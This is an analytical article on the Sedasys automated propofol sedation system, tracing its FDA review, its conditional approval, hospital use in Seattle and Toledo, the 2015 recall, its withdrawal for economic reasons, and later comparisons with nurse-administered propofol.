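According to the FDA, the panel believed that the machine's extra monitoring raised the standard of care, and liked the automatic oxygen delivery. Panel members worried about over-sedation, the small number of centres and the varied treatment of the comparison group. They also noted that the endpoint was a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for harm to patients. A short dip in oxygen saturation usually does a healthy person no damage.

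All ten members wanted one person, with at least a nurse's training, to do nothing but monitor the device and manage the patient's airway. They voted 9 to 1 for training that included advanced airway management and the pharmacology of propofol and opioids, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, for a controlled launch and a study after approval. They also voted 6 to 4 to limit the device to patients aged 70 or under, but the FDA and Ethicon later dropped the age limit and restricted use by ASA class instead.

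One member proposed excluding upper endoscopy, where the trial had missed its goal, but nobody seconded the motion. The FDA later explained that it relied mainly on the colonoscopy results because colonoscopy involves longer sedation, which should reveal more problems. That reasoning fits poorly with the trial, in which 12 per cent of Sedasys patients desaturated during upper endoscopy and only 5 per cent during colonoscopy.

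The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the device at the meeting. Its objections included a lack of safety data and limits on how well the machine measured oxygen saturation, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC Review. The society's members stood to lose work to the machine, and Ethicon stood to earn money from it.

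Ethicon took the vote as support for its central claim. BioSpace's *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial* reports the company's statement that the panel had voted 9 to 1 that physician and nurse teams did not need training in general anaesthesia. The only 9 to 1 vote in the FDA's summary is on training, and the panel also called for advanced airway skills in that vote. If Ethicon meant this vote, it left out the call for those skills.

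### Rejection and appeal

The FDA did not follow its panel. On 26 February 2010 its device centre told Ethicon that the application was not approvable, because the data did not give reasonable assurance of safety. The FDA later gave three reasons:

- The episodes of unintended deep sedation did not justify departing from the propofol label's limit on who may give the drug.
- Ethicon had proposed a course on managing such episodes, but no clinical study had shown that patients did well when staff had taken it.
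- An additional programme in advanced airway skills was not enough to make propofol safe in the hands of people without anaesthetic training, and nobody had tested that programme in a suitable setting either.

A Johnson & Johnson spokeswoman said the letter did not mean that the FDA had found Sedasys unsafe or ineffective, and that it offered routes to approval such as further clinical studies, as Tsikitas reported in *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*. In March 2010 Ethicon instead asked the agency to treat the letter as a formal denial, which gave the company a right of appeal. By the end of May regulators in Europe and Canada had approved the device.

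The FDA issued the formal denial on 26 October 2010 and granted the appeal ten days later. This was only the second time in 20 years that a company had appealed directly to the commissioner, and the previous company to do so had lost, according to FDAnews' *Hamburg Agrees to Hear Appeal of Rejection of Ethicon Device*.

A new panel of nine experts was due to hear the case on 14 December 2011. The FDA's meeting notice, *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011), sets out the arguments on both sides.

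The device centre called the deep sedation among Sedasys patients a "serious safety signal" and would have restricted the device to people trained in general anaesthesia, which would have defeated its purpose. Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anaesthesia were transient and that none of the five patients had apnoea or low oxygen. It added that the safeguards were meant to stop deep sedation from progressing that far, and that Sedasys patients had less desaturation overall.

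Ethicon's point about the five patients is relevant but is based on very few people. Even if general anaesthesia reached in this way stopped the breathing of 45 per cent of patients, there would be about a one in 20 chance that all five kept breathing. The lower desaturation across the whole group is better evidence, although it cannot show how a team would cope with the rare patient who needs a mask or a breathing tube.

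Ethicon argued that the trial had already validated its training course, because the investigators had trained beforehand and their patients had done well. The device centre wanted a study designed to test the training. Ethicon could reasonably claim that trained teams could run routine procedures. But the trial had no untrained teams for comparison, and it produced too few emergencies to test the most important part of the course, rescuing a patient who has stopped breathing.

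The device centre said Ethicon should have compared Sedasys with propofol given without the machine by people trained in general anaesthesia, as the drug's label requires. According to The Hospitalist's *FDA Review of Propofol Administration Device in Limbo*, the agency argued in its denial letter that without this comparison it could not tell what risks the machine itself added. Ethicon answered that midazolam and an opioid were the right comparison because Sedasys would replace them.

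Who was right depends on which patients would get the machine. Ethicon's trial made the right comparison for patients who would otherwise have had midazolam, but not for those who would otherwise have had an anaesthesiologist, because it did not measure the effect of losing a trained rescuer. Ethicon evidently had both markets in mind. In Johnson & Johnson's press release, the trial's principal investigator, Daniel Pambianco, praised the machine for matching the skill of the sedation team to "the actual requirements of less complex cases". Supporters also expected it to cut the cost of endoscopy, according to *FDA Reconsiders Approval of Personalized Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review. The obvious saving is the anaesthesia professional's fee.

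In the BioSpace statement, Ethicon also argued that the Sedasys label did not have to match propofol's. It said FDA policy lets a device's label differ from a drug's under certain conditions on indication, route and dose, and that Sedasys met them. The company added that most gastroenterologists lacked broad access to anaesthesiologists.

The hearing before the independent experts never took place. Ethicon withdrew its petition on 28 November 2011, according to the FDA's second notice under the same title (December 2011). FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to "Expeditious" Review* (2011) reports that the company dropped the appeal because the agency had agreed to conduct its own review of the denial.

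### Approval with a rescuer on site

On 29 February 2012 the FDA sent an approvable letter, meaning it was prepared to approve the device once Ethicon had settled the remaining points. The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Sedasys Sedation System Now "Approvable," Though Some Questions Remain* reports that Johnson & Johnson's finance chief told investors these points concerned follow-up data, user training and observation after launch. The FDA approved the device on 3 May 2013, just over five years after the application.

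The FDA cites no new safety trial between 2010 and 2013. The 2007 results were the same ones it had rejected, and it still listed more frequent deep sedation as the device's risk. The plan for dealing with that risk had changed. An independent body, the International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists, had written a new training course, and Ethicon accepted that an anaesthesia professional would have to be immediately available. The agency had objected in 2010 that nobody had shown the training to work. There was still no evidence that it did in 2013, so the agency required a trained rescuer on site until there was.

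Johnson & Johnson presented the result differently, claiming in a press release that Sedasys "reduces risks associated with oversedation" on the grounds that patients had fewer and milder episodes of low oxygen. The claim is defensible if "risks" means low oxygen, but a reader could easily conclude that the machine made over-sedation itself less common.

The approval covered both colonoscopy and upper endoscopy and came with three main conditions.

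The FDA required that each patient have one team member who monitored them and managed the sedation, and who took no part in the procedure. The panel had asked for a team of three, but the FDA decided that the number of nurses in the room did not matter as long as this condition was met. This rule is stricter than ordinary practice for moderate sedation, so Sedasys could have required an extra member of staff in some units.

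The required training covered the pharmacology of propofol, how to recognise high-risk patients and deepening sedation, how to use capnometry to judge whether a patient was breathing adequately, and how to treat a blocked airway or weak breathing. The new course taught the theory online and then put staff through five simulated emergencies. The FDA thought the course exceeded the sedation training that gastroenterology teams usually received, but left open whether simulation could replace the hands-on experience that anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists get in training.

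The FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available, which it defined as "available on site to respond to an emergency situation". The professional did not have to see the patient or agree to the sedation beforehand. The agency expected Ethicon to write the requirement into its contract with every facility, and it also had to appear on the device's label.

This condition excluded much of Ethicon's intended market. The company had argued that gastroenterologists needed Sedasys because they lacked access to anaesthesiologists, but it could now sell the machine only where an anaesthesiologist or other anaesthesia professional was already in the building.

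The FDA's summary restates the restrictions in the approval order and describes the required labelling, but it gives no maximum number of Sedasys machines that one professional could cover, sets no response time, and does not require the professional to be free of other patients. Someone on site but alone with an anaesthetised patient might satisfy the definition's wording and still be unable to leave. Facilities would have to settle such questions themselves.

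The American Society of Anesthesiologists set up a committee to examine the restrictions and planned to talk to Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* in Becker's ASC Review.

### Two studies that could have lifted the restriction

The FDA made approval conditional on two further studies in routine practice. If both went well, the agency could remove the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site.

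One study tested whether staff responded to alarms. It was to enrol 866 patients, allowing for 3 per cent to drop out, and to record every fall in oxygen saturation that reached the yellow or red alarm level. Staff had to assess the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and give appropriate treatment after a red one. A committee would review any apparent failure to respond, and a single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place.

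Allowing no failures made the test severe. If teams had a 99 per cent chance of responding to each alarm and the study recorded 200 alarms, the chance of no failures would be 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. However, staff may be more alert than usual when they know someone is recording their responses, which would make the test easier to pass. The FDA's description also specifies records of the saturation alarms but not of the apnoea alarm, which gives an earlier warning.

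The other study, which was to enrol 7,430 patients, 15 times as many as had used Sedasys in the 2007 trial, counted rescues. A rescue was hands-on help with the airway that an anaesthesia professional had to give because of over-sedation, after the gastroenterologist's team had tried and failed. The study would fail if the first rescue resulted from a flaw in the training. It could continue if that rescue would have been necessary whatever the training, but a second rescue for any reason would mean failure.

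The FDA wanted 99 per cent confidence that rescues happened in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, and the sample size follows from that target. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the expected number of rescues among 7,430 patients would be 7.43. The chance of seeing none would be 0.999 to the power of 7,430, or about 0.06 per cent, and the chance of seeing exactly one would be about 0.44 per cent. These add up to 0.5 per cent, the share that a two-sided 99 per cent interval leaves beyond its upper end. One rescue in 7,430 patients therefore puts the upper limit at almost exactly 1 in 1,000, and two would push it above.

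To be reasonably sure of passing the study, Sedasys would have needed a true rescue rate well below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, there would have been two or more rescues, enough to fail, about 89 per cent of the time. Even at 1 in 5,000, it would have failed about 44 per cent of the time. If Sedasys had passed, the number of rescues still might not have matched the number of patients who would come to harm without an anaesthesia professional nearby. Every patient in the study would have had one nearby, and a team may call for help sooner when it is close.

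## Sedasys in hospital use and its withdrawal

In September 2014, 16 months after the FDA approved Sedasys, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle became the first US hospital to use it routinely. Patients recovered faster than those who had received midazolam and an opioid the year before, and staff recorded few breathing problems. Ethicon nevertheless announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the Sedasys business. Most of the evidence suggests that it left for financial reasons rather than safety concerns.

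### How Virginia Mason used the machine

*Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) reports that the hospital wanted Sedasys because it could not schedule enough anaesthesia professionals for its endoscopy unit, where demand changed at short notice. Ethicon kept ownership of the machines and charged about $50 per case, so the hospital had nothing to buy. The hospital did not bill patients for the sedation.

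A gastroenterologist performed the colonoscopy and gave spoken orders for the propofol. A specially trained nurse operated the machine, and a technician helped with tasks such as removing polyps. An anaesthesia professional was in the same building. Lin and colleagues describe the 17 gastroenterologists as highly experienced, and all were certified in advanced cardiac life support.

The hospital selected patients partly by keeping the Sedasys machines in a unit that treated only low-risk outpatients. A separate unit took sicker outpatients, all inpatients and complex procedures. No patient with chronic obstructive lung disease or chronic heart failure received Sedasys. The body mass index limit was 40, compared with 35 in the trial. About 37 patients were in ASA class III, which was outside the approved use, because of conditions such as kidney or liver disease that the doctors did not expect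 to affect sedation.

The unit began with two machines. By December 2014 it had seven, and they handled almost all of its low-risk endoscopies.

### The first year

Lin and colleagues compared 2,677 Sedasys colonoscopies, performed up to August 2015, with 2,286 that the same doctors had performed with midazolam and fentanyl in the previous 12 months.

| | Sedasys | Midazolam and fentanyl |
|---|---|---|
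| Colonoscopies completed | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Patients with a polyp found | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Mean procedure time (minutes) | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 31.0 | 45.6 |
| Awake on arrival in the recovery room | 83.3% | 49.2% |

The difference in polyp detection was not significant at the study's threshold. Patients clearly recovered faster, although this was probably due more to propofol than to the machine. The recorded times included getting dressed and waiting for an escort, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Faster recovery cut overtime among recovery room staff by 32 per cent, saving the hospital more than $14,000 a month.

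Staff recorded 20 cases of mild desaturation, which they treated by lifting the patient's chin and reducing or pausing the propofol. They also recorded 21 cases of low blood pressure without symptoms and four of marked agitation or discomfort from too little sedation. Two patients needed mask ventilation, each for less than a minute. In one case the endoscopist called an anaesthesiologist, who did not need to act because the patient recovered quickly. One patient died two weeks after the procedure from a bowel disease that the colonoscopy had revealed, and the doctors did not think the sedation had contributed.

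Sedation caused two serious adverse events by Lin and colleagues' own definition, which includes mask ventilation and an emergency call for anaesthesia staff, although they conclude that it caused none.

The count of mild desaturations is probably too low. Staff in Seattle recorded them in 0.7 per cent of patients, whereas the monitors in the 2007 trial detected desaturation in 5 per cent of Sedasys colonoscopies. The Seattle staff may have missed brief episodes, as staff in the trial evidently did, but they are much less likely to have missed a patient who needed a mask.

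The study cannot show whether Sedasys was safer than the older drugs, because it has no adverse event data for the comparison group. Patients and staff also knew which method they were using, and five authors had been consultants to the maker. A smaller study from the hospital's first three months, with 244 Sedasys patients and 328 on midazolam and fentanyl, found similar rates of adverse events in both groups, but it was far too small to detect a difference in rare harm.

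### Larger doses than in the trial

Patients in Seattle received an average of 250.7 mg of propofol, about 2.4 times the average for colonoscopies in the trial, partly because endoscopists gradually stopped giving fentanyl first and used more propofol to make up for it. By the end of the year, most of them preferred propofol alone.

The average rate must have been high as well. If the pump ran for the 22 minutes of a typical procedure plus the three-minute loading dose, it delivered about 10 mg a minute. For an 80 kg patient that is roughly 124 µg/kg/min, well above the 25 to 75 that the FDA gives as the usual range for maintaining sedation. The rate would fall to 75 only if the average patient weighed about 130 kg. This estimate is crude because it includes the loading dose and any extra doses.

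Some patients may therefore have been more deeply sedated than the label allowed. But a patient who has had no fentanyl needs more propofol for the same effect, and the handset should have prevented staff from raising the rate once a patient stopped responding. The study graded patients' consciousness only when they reached the recovery room, so it does not show how deeply they were sedated during the procedure. Because the trial used much smaller doses, its safety record is probably not a reliable guide to the machine's safety as it was used in Seattle.

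### Comparison with the FDA's test

Lin and colleagues reported that no anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient in 2,677 colonoscopies. Dividing 3 by 2,677 gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of about 1.1 rescues per 1,000 patients.

By the FDA's stricter 99 per cent standard, Seattle's upper limit is about 2 per 1,000, twice the agency's target. A perfect first year at one hospital was therefore encouraging but not enough to remove the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site.

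The count was also close to being one instead of zero. One endoscopist called for help, and the anaesthesiologist might have taken over if the patient had recovered a little more slowly.

The hospital also used Sedasys for about 900 upper endoscopies in the same year. It reported them separately, and they are not included in these figures. Lin and colleagues found these procedures harder to learn and manage.

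### Alarms in Toledo

*Sedation device could replace doctors* (Americus Times-Recorder, 2015) describes a procedure with Sedasys that its reporter watched at ProMedica Toledo Hospital in Ohio. The procedure took about ten minutes, and the alarm sounded more than once for low blood oxygen. Each time, a nurse told the patient to take a deep breath, and the reading recovered. The reporter thought the patient's readings were fine and that an anaesthesiologist would probably have tolerated them.

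Strict alarm limits made the gastroenterologist and his two nurses pay close attention to the patient, which is useful when none of them has trained in anaesthesia. The limits also set off alarms for harmless dips, and staff who hear many such alarms may start to respond more slowly.

The hospital had been short of anaesthesiologists, and its managers liked the results. Michael Basista, the gastroenterologist, said in AORN's *The Next-Generation Anesthesia Machines* that his patients used to spend more than an hour in recovery, but with Sedasys they were ready to leave in about 15 minutes. The hospital hoped to add two or three procedures a day to each room's usual 15.

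### The professional dispute

Karen Sibert, an anaesthesiologist at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, did not object to automation itself, and in *Sedasys for anesthesia* (Sibert, 2013) she called it shortsighted for anaesthesiologists to think they must personally provide all sedation. Her main objection was that the patient might still be unable to breathe after the machine stopped the propofol, and she asked who in the room would have the skill to keep the airway open until the drug wore off. She thought the danger was greatest in upper endoscopy, where the endoscope fills much of the mouth and throat.

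Sibert also doubted that patient selection would work under pressure. A scheduling error might put someone with sleep apnoea or heart disease on the list, and a team in a hurry might not stop to call an anaesthesiologist. She accepted that severe harm might be rare and that the savings might outweigh it on average, but noted that a patient who was harmed would judge the trade-off differently.

Jay Horowitz, a nurse anaesthetist who runs an anaesthesia company in Florida, told AORN that Sedasys could be "a very appropriate and helpful tool", but he preferred a professional who had interviewed and assessed the patient. The FDA's approval did not require such a professional.

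Endoscopists replied that anaesthesiologists were doing work that did not require them. Lin told Ready that using an anaesthesiologist for every colonoscopy was "an inefficient use of healthcare resources". He and his colleagues argue that Sedasys frees anaesthesia professionals for harder cases. Soeren Mattke, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a similar point to Ready. In a study partly funded by Ethicon, his team had found that more than two-thirds of anaesthesia services in endoscopy went to low-risk patients, at a cost of about $1 billion a year.

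Seattle's experience counters part of Sibert's case. The separate unit for low-risk patients made a scheduling error less likely, and the doctors and nurses there successfully managed two patients who briefly needed mask ventilation. But two cases are little evidence of how such teams would cope with a patient who was difficult to ventilate, and the doctors were experienced and had an anaesthesia professional in the building. Her concern about upper endoscopy is also consistent with the difficulties that Lin and colleagues describe.

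Some anaesthesiologists took a middle position. Kirk Shelley of Yale told Ready that the anaesthesiologist did not have to be in the room all the time but would always have to be nearby. John Pawlowski of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston expected automated systems to be safer than people, whose attention fades over a long procedure. The American Society of Anesthesiologists dropped its outright opposition when approval became likely and pushed instead for restrictive guidelines, which it issued in 2014 without endorsing the machine.

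### The 2015 recall

In May 2015 Ethicon began a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious category, for faults with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA's data appear in *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a page in the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' medical device database. Some hospitals had disinfected the machine by methods not listed in its instructions, which degraded the plastic of the control unit. That unit housed the infusion pump and the dosing software, which may explain the Class I classification.

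The recall covered 14 units, according to PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System*. Neither database lists any injuries, though injuries would not necessarily appear in their entries.

Ethicon carried out the recall with a letter to hospitals dated 27 May 2015. It asked them to inform everyone who used Sedasys, keep the notice on display, return a form within three working days and contact the company with any concerns about the condition of their machines. The entry does not mention repairs or replacements. The FDA closed the recall on 2 May 2016, after Ethicon had announced the withdrawal of Sedasys.

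The recall covered 14 machines, which also indicates how few were in use. Virginia Mason had seven by the end of 2014, so if the recall included every machine in US hospitals, about half were in one endoscopy unit in Seattle.

### The end of Sedasys

Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, quotes the company as saying it wanted to focus on "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities". Johnson & Johnson had recently announced a restructuring of its medical device business that would cut about 3,000 jobs.

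Ready (2016), in *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny*, confirms that the decision to withdraw Sedasys came in March 2016. The machine had been in routine use for about 18 months by then, since Virginia Mason had started using it in September 2014. The Americus Times-Recorder counted four hospitals using it in May 2015. Gapinski (2016), in the magazine Outpatient Surgery, puts the withdrawal less than a year into a limited rollout, which cannot be right for the rollout as a whole. Ethicon closed the Sedasys division at the end of 2016, according to Lin and colleagues.

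Ethicon denied that safety had influenced its decision. The company had an interest in saying so, but Andrew Ross, head of gastroenterology at Virginia Mason, gave a similar account. He told Gapinski that the company had described the decision as "driven purely by economics". He regretted losing the machine, which his hospital had used for more than 8,000 procedures.

Sales were disappointing. An unnamed insider told the Wall Street Journal that interest had never met expectations, and Becker's ASC's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* cites MarketWatch for a similar remark by an insider. The Journal and MarketWatch belong to the same company, so both remarks may come from a single source. The known numbers support the claim, however. At $50 each, 8,000 procedures would have brought Ethicon about $400,000 from what was probably its busiest customer, which is very little for a device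 that had taken more than a decade to develop and approve.

Weak sales and the restructuring together explain why Johnson & Johnson gave up. They don't explain why so few hospitals wanted the machine.

### Who paid and who saved

The best-supported explanation is how US insurers paid for sedation. Carl Noback, medical director of an anaesthesia services company, described the problem to Gapinski. A hospital and its gastroenterologist typically received a fixed, bundled payment that covered the colonoscopy and any sedation drugs and equipment. An anaesthesia professional who gave propofol billed the insurer separately, usually for $600 to $2,000. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, but nobody could bill separately for it.

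If a hospital replaced a $600 anaesthesia service with a $150 Sedasys case, the insurer would save the full $600, but the hospital would pay the $150 out of its bundled payment. The hospital, which had to decide whether to use the machine, would therefore spend $150 more even though the total cost of sedation fell by $450.

The hospital could recoup some of that cost through faster patient recovery. Virginia Mason's overtime savings come to roughly $45 a case if spread over all its Sedasys procedures in the first year. That nearly covered its $50 fee but would have covered less than a third of a $150 fee. It is unclear why the quoted prices differ so much. Virginia Mason may have had favourable terms as an early customer, or the $50 may not have included the disposable parts.

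Extra procedures could also have paid for the machine. If the Toledo hospital had raised each room's daily total from 15 procedures to 17 or 18, Sedasys would have cost it about $2,600 to $3,600 per room per day. To cover that, each additional colonoscopy would have had to earn $900 to $1,700 after its other costs.

Loma Linda University Medical Center in California did not find the machine efficient. Its head of gastroenterology, Michael Volk, told Gapinski before the withdrawal that the hospital had first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient. It later reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate with the older drugs, because of the cost of disposable parts and the longer set-up time. He thought Sedasys made sedation safer and more satisfying for those patients but brought the hospital no additional payment.

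Volk and the Seattle doctors proposed opposite changes to the payment rules, either of which might have helped Sedasys. Volk wanted Medicare to separate the sedation fee from the procedure fee, which could have let hospitals charge for using the machine. Lin and colleagues looked forward to broader bundled payments for colonoscopy. If these payments also covered the anaesthesia professional, a practice that chose cheaper sedation would keep the saving.

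### Other explanations

Noback also blamed the limits on which patients could have Sedasys. He said very few patients were in ASA class I and most colonoscopy patients were in class II or III. But the approval included class II, and in Seattle 31 per cent of Sedasys patients were in class I and 67 per cent in class II. That unit treated only low-risk patients, so the proportions would be lower elsewhere. A large hospital still had thousands of eligible patients a year under these limits.

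There is little evidence that endoscopists abandoned Sedasys because it sedated patients too lightly. Ready reported in 2015 that many patients and doctors wanted deep sedation, and its approval covered only minimal to moderate sedation. But Seattle's staff recorded only four cases of marked agitation or discomfort, and Loma Linda kept the machine specifically for patients who were hard to sedate. None of the people Gapinski interviewed about the withdrawal gave light sedation as a reason.

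The requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site probably mattered more. The users Gapinski names were all hospitals, which were likely to have such a person in the building anyway. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer in South Carolina, told Gapinski that some endoscopy practices had wanted to use Sedasys without an anaesthesia professional on site, which he called "off-label and dangerous". He suspected that fear of lawsuits had deterred others. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee on Sedasys, said it was unclear whether the professional had to be in the room, a few minutes away or just in the institution. The FDA's definition did allow the professional to be elsewhere in the building.

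Because of this requirement, a hospital also needed the cooperation of its own anaesthesia department. Lin told Ready that Virginia Mason probably could not have adopted Sedasys if its anaesthesiologists had opposed it. They knew they could not meet the demand for sedation, and they continued to treat high-risk patients. In Toledo, the hospital's head of surgical services had to overcome objections from staff. Becker's ASC reports "tremendous pushback" from anaesthesiologists over safety, but there is no count of hospitals that turned Sedasys down for this reason. By 2016 the opposition had softened, and Apfelbaum told Gapinski he was disappointed by the withdrawal.

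The two post-approval studies that the FDA had ordered could have led to the removal of the on-site requirement. The larger study was to count rescues by anaesthesia professionals and every patient who needed mask ventilation or an artificial airway, according to Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*, a database entry that reproduces the FDA's summary. The study would therefore have included cases like the two in Seattle, which the endoscopy team handled itself.

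It is unclear whether Ethicon finished either study. Virginia Mason's 8,000 procedures suggest that finding 7,430 patients was feasible, but Ross did not report how many rescues those procedures involved, and patients treated outside the study would not have counted towards it.

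## Propofol sedation by trained nurses without the machine

When Ethicon closed its Sedasys division at the end of 2016, Virginia Mason's nurses and endoscopists knew how to use propofol but no longer had the machine to deliver it, so they used ordinary hospital pumps. The hospital, the type of patient and most of the rules stayed the same, so the change gives some idea of how much of the safety record came from the machine rather than from choosing low-risk patients, training the staff, limiting the dose and having a nurse watch each patient.

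### The Sedasys protocol on an ordinary pump

Lin (2017), in *Sedation for routine gastrointestinal endoscopic procedures*, calls the new method nurse-administered propofol continuous infusion sedation and describes its dosing and safety protocol as identical to that of Sedasys. By that account, the endoscopist still chose the rate and the nurse set the pump, within the Sedasys limits on the starting rate, the size of each increase and the wait that followed. Lin confirms that the maximum rate remained 200 µg/kg/min. Fentanyl beforehand was optional, and the hospital used the method only for fairly healthy outpatients having routine procedures.

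The pump was a standard programmable model. Lin mentions no link between it and the patient's monitors, so the nurse presumably had to take the place of the automatic cut-off by noticing a fall in oxygen saturation or a missed breath, stopping the pump by hand and turning up the oxygen.

The value of Sedasys's cut-off depends on how long a nurse would take to stop the pump. In the first Sedasys year, the average infusion in Seattle ran at roughly 10 mg a minute, so a 30-second delay would have added 5 mg, a small amount compared with the 250 mg that an average patient received. At the maximum rate, however, an 80 kg patient gets 16 mg a minute, and three minutes of inattention would add 48 mg, more than two of Sedasys's extra doses. The cut-off was therefore most useful when nobody was paying attention, and having a nurse with no other task also guards against that.

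Nurses elsewhere in the United States have usually given propofol as a series of injections. Lin describes a typical initial dose of 30 to 50 mg, followed by 10 to 20 mg every 30 to 60 seconds, although the FDA advises waiting much longer between doses. His group expected a steady infusion to be safer and more effective, even though infusions had disappointed other centres.

### Results with and without the machine

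*Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared patients who had the nurse-run infusion between December 2016 and July 2017 with two groups the hospital had treated earlier.

| | Nurse-run infusion | Sedasys | Midazolam and fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,331 | 3,603 | 3,809 |
| Mean recovery time (minutes) | 24.8 | 31.7 | 52.4 |
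| Awake on arrival in the recovery room | 86.6% | 82.8% | 40.8% |
| Patients who needed mask ventilation | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Mask ventilation per 1,000 patients | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

No patient on the nurse-run infusion had a serious complication from sedation. Patients and clinicians were generally more satisfied with it than with either alternative. According to Lin, most endoscopists and nurses found it easier to use than Sedasys in its first weeks.

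The Sedasys group almost certainly includes the 2,677 colonoscopies from the machine's first year. Lin's review also reports 926 upper endoscopies from a one-year group, and the two counts add up to exactly the Sedasys group's 3,603. The mask ventilations also match, with two during colonoscopy (0.7 per 1,000) and six during upper endoscopy (6.5 per 1,000). If both procedures carried the same risk, the chance of six or more of the eight cases occurring during upper endoscopy would be about 1 in 200.

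An Oregon surgery centre had a similar experience without a machine. Nurses there gave propofol in 9,152 cases under a protocol that an anaesthesiologist helped write, according to *Nurses can safely administer propofol sedation in ASC settings with physician supervision* in Becker's ASC. All seven patients with serious breathing trouble were having an upper endoscopy. Three stopped breathing for a long time, three had a spasm that closed the vocal cords, and one inhaled stomach contents or saliva and went to hospital. The type of procedure seems to matter at least as much as the type of pump. But it does not explain the lower count in Seattle's nurse-run group, because 28 per cent of those patients had an upper endoscopy, compared with 26 per cent of the Sedasys group.

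### Why the comparison cannot settle the machine's value

Patients on the nurse-run infusion needed mask ventilation half as often as those on Sedasys, but there were very few cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the nurse-run rate to the Sedasys rate runs from about an eighth to two, so the machine might have halved the need for a mask or increased it about eightfold. An early report on the first 490 patients included two of the four cases, which shows how much a couple of patients can change the rate.

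The study would have needed about 12,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in mask ventilations from 2 to 4 per 1,000. It would have needed about 235,000 in each to detect a doubling of serious harm from 1 in 10,000.

The comparison also favours the nurses because the hospital used the machine first. The Sedasys patients came from the machine's first year, when the staff were learning to use propofol. By December 2016 the hospital had performed more than 8,000 procedures with the machine, and its staff had seen how patients respond to a given infusion rate while a device paused the drug whenever oxygen saturation fell too far. Some of the nurses' later success may therefore come from their hospital's experience with Sedasys, and a hospital that began with an ordinary pump might do worse.

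Mean recovery times in Seattle varied between studies even when the drugs were the same. After midazolam and fentanyl, the mean was 39.1 minutes in the comparison group for the first months of Sedasys, 45.6 in the first-year colonoscopy study and 52.4 in the 2021 study. The mix of procedures differed, but the 13-minute spread is still nearly twice the 7-minute advantage of the nurse-run infusion over Sedasys. The much larger gap between propofol and the older drugs is more convincing, and the randomised trial of Sedasys had already found faster recovery with propofol.

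### Higher doses without the machine

Propofol doses in Seattle seem to have risen again once the machine was gone. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lee, Nagra and colleagues, 2021) covers patients sedated at the hospital in early 2018. Some drank heavily, used marijuana or opioids daily, or had post-traumatic stress disorder. Even the 786 patients in the comparison group, who had none of these conditions, received an average of 4.7 mg/kg of propofol for a colonoscopy. For an 80 kg patient that is 376 mg, about 50% more than the average in the first Sedasys year.

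If the pump ran for about 25 minutes, the average rate was near 190 µg/kg/min, just under the protocol's ceiling. The comparison group received 3.2 mg/kg during upper endoscopies lasting seven to nine minutes. That dose is more than most healthy adults need to become unconscious, according to the FDA's figures, but it has a weaker effect when a pump delivers it over several minutes than when it is injected all at once.

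Lin and colleagues call the method moderate sedation, but with doses this large, some patients were probably deeply sedated for part of the time. Lee and colleagues nevertheless counted only 26 adverse events from sedation across all groups, none of them serious. If a ceiling of 200 µg/kg/min still allows deep sedation, it cannot explain much of the safety record. The staff's ability to keep a deeply sedated patient breathing probably mattered more.

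### The wider record

The largest body of evidence comes from 646,080 procedures worldwide in which nurses gave propofol or endoscopists directed its use. Lin reports four deaths, 11 emergency intubations and no permanent neurological injury. About 1 patient in 1,000 needed brief mask ventilation, close to the rate for Seattle's nurse-run infusion and about half the rate for Sedasys patients there. Popovici and colleagues cite a review of more than 36,000 endoscopies with nurse-administered propofol, in which fewer than 0.2 per cent of patients needed assisted ventilation and none died or had a permanent injury. In another study, 0.016 per cent of more than 24,000 patients had a major adverse event.

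A much gentler method also had good results in Montreal. *Endoscopist-Directed Propofol as an Adjunct to Standard Sedation* (Heron, Golden and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 4,930 patients, most of whom had propofol on top of midazolam, with or without fentanyl. Nurses injected 20 mg of propofol, then usually 10 mg at a time, for an average total of 34.5 mg. Nobody died or needed a ventilator. One patient, an 87-year-old with liver failure and a massive bleed, deteriorated and went to the emergency department. The study had no comparison group, and staff may not have recorded every brief problem.

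Given these series, the machine is unlikely to account for most of Sedasys's good record on serious harm. Teams without it also rarely harmed healthy patients, so the cut-off had little serious harm to prevent. It may still have prevented brief falls in oxygen, but the 2007 trial did not test this because it compared Sedasys only with the older drugs.

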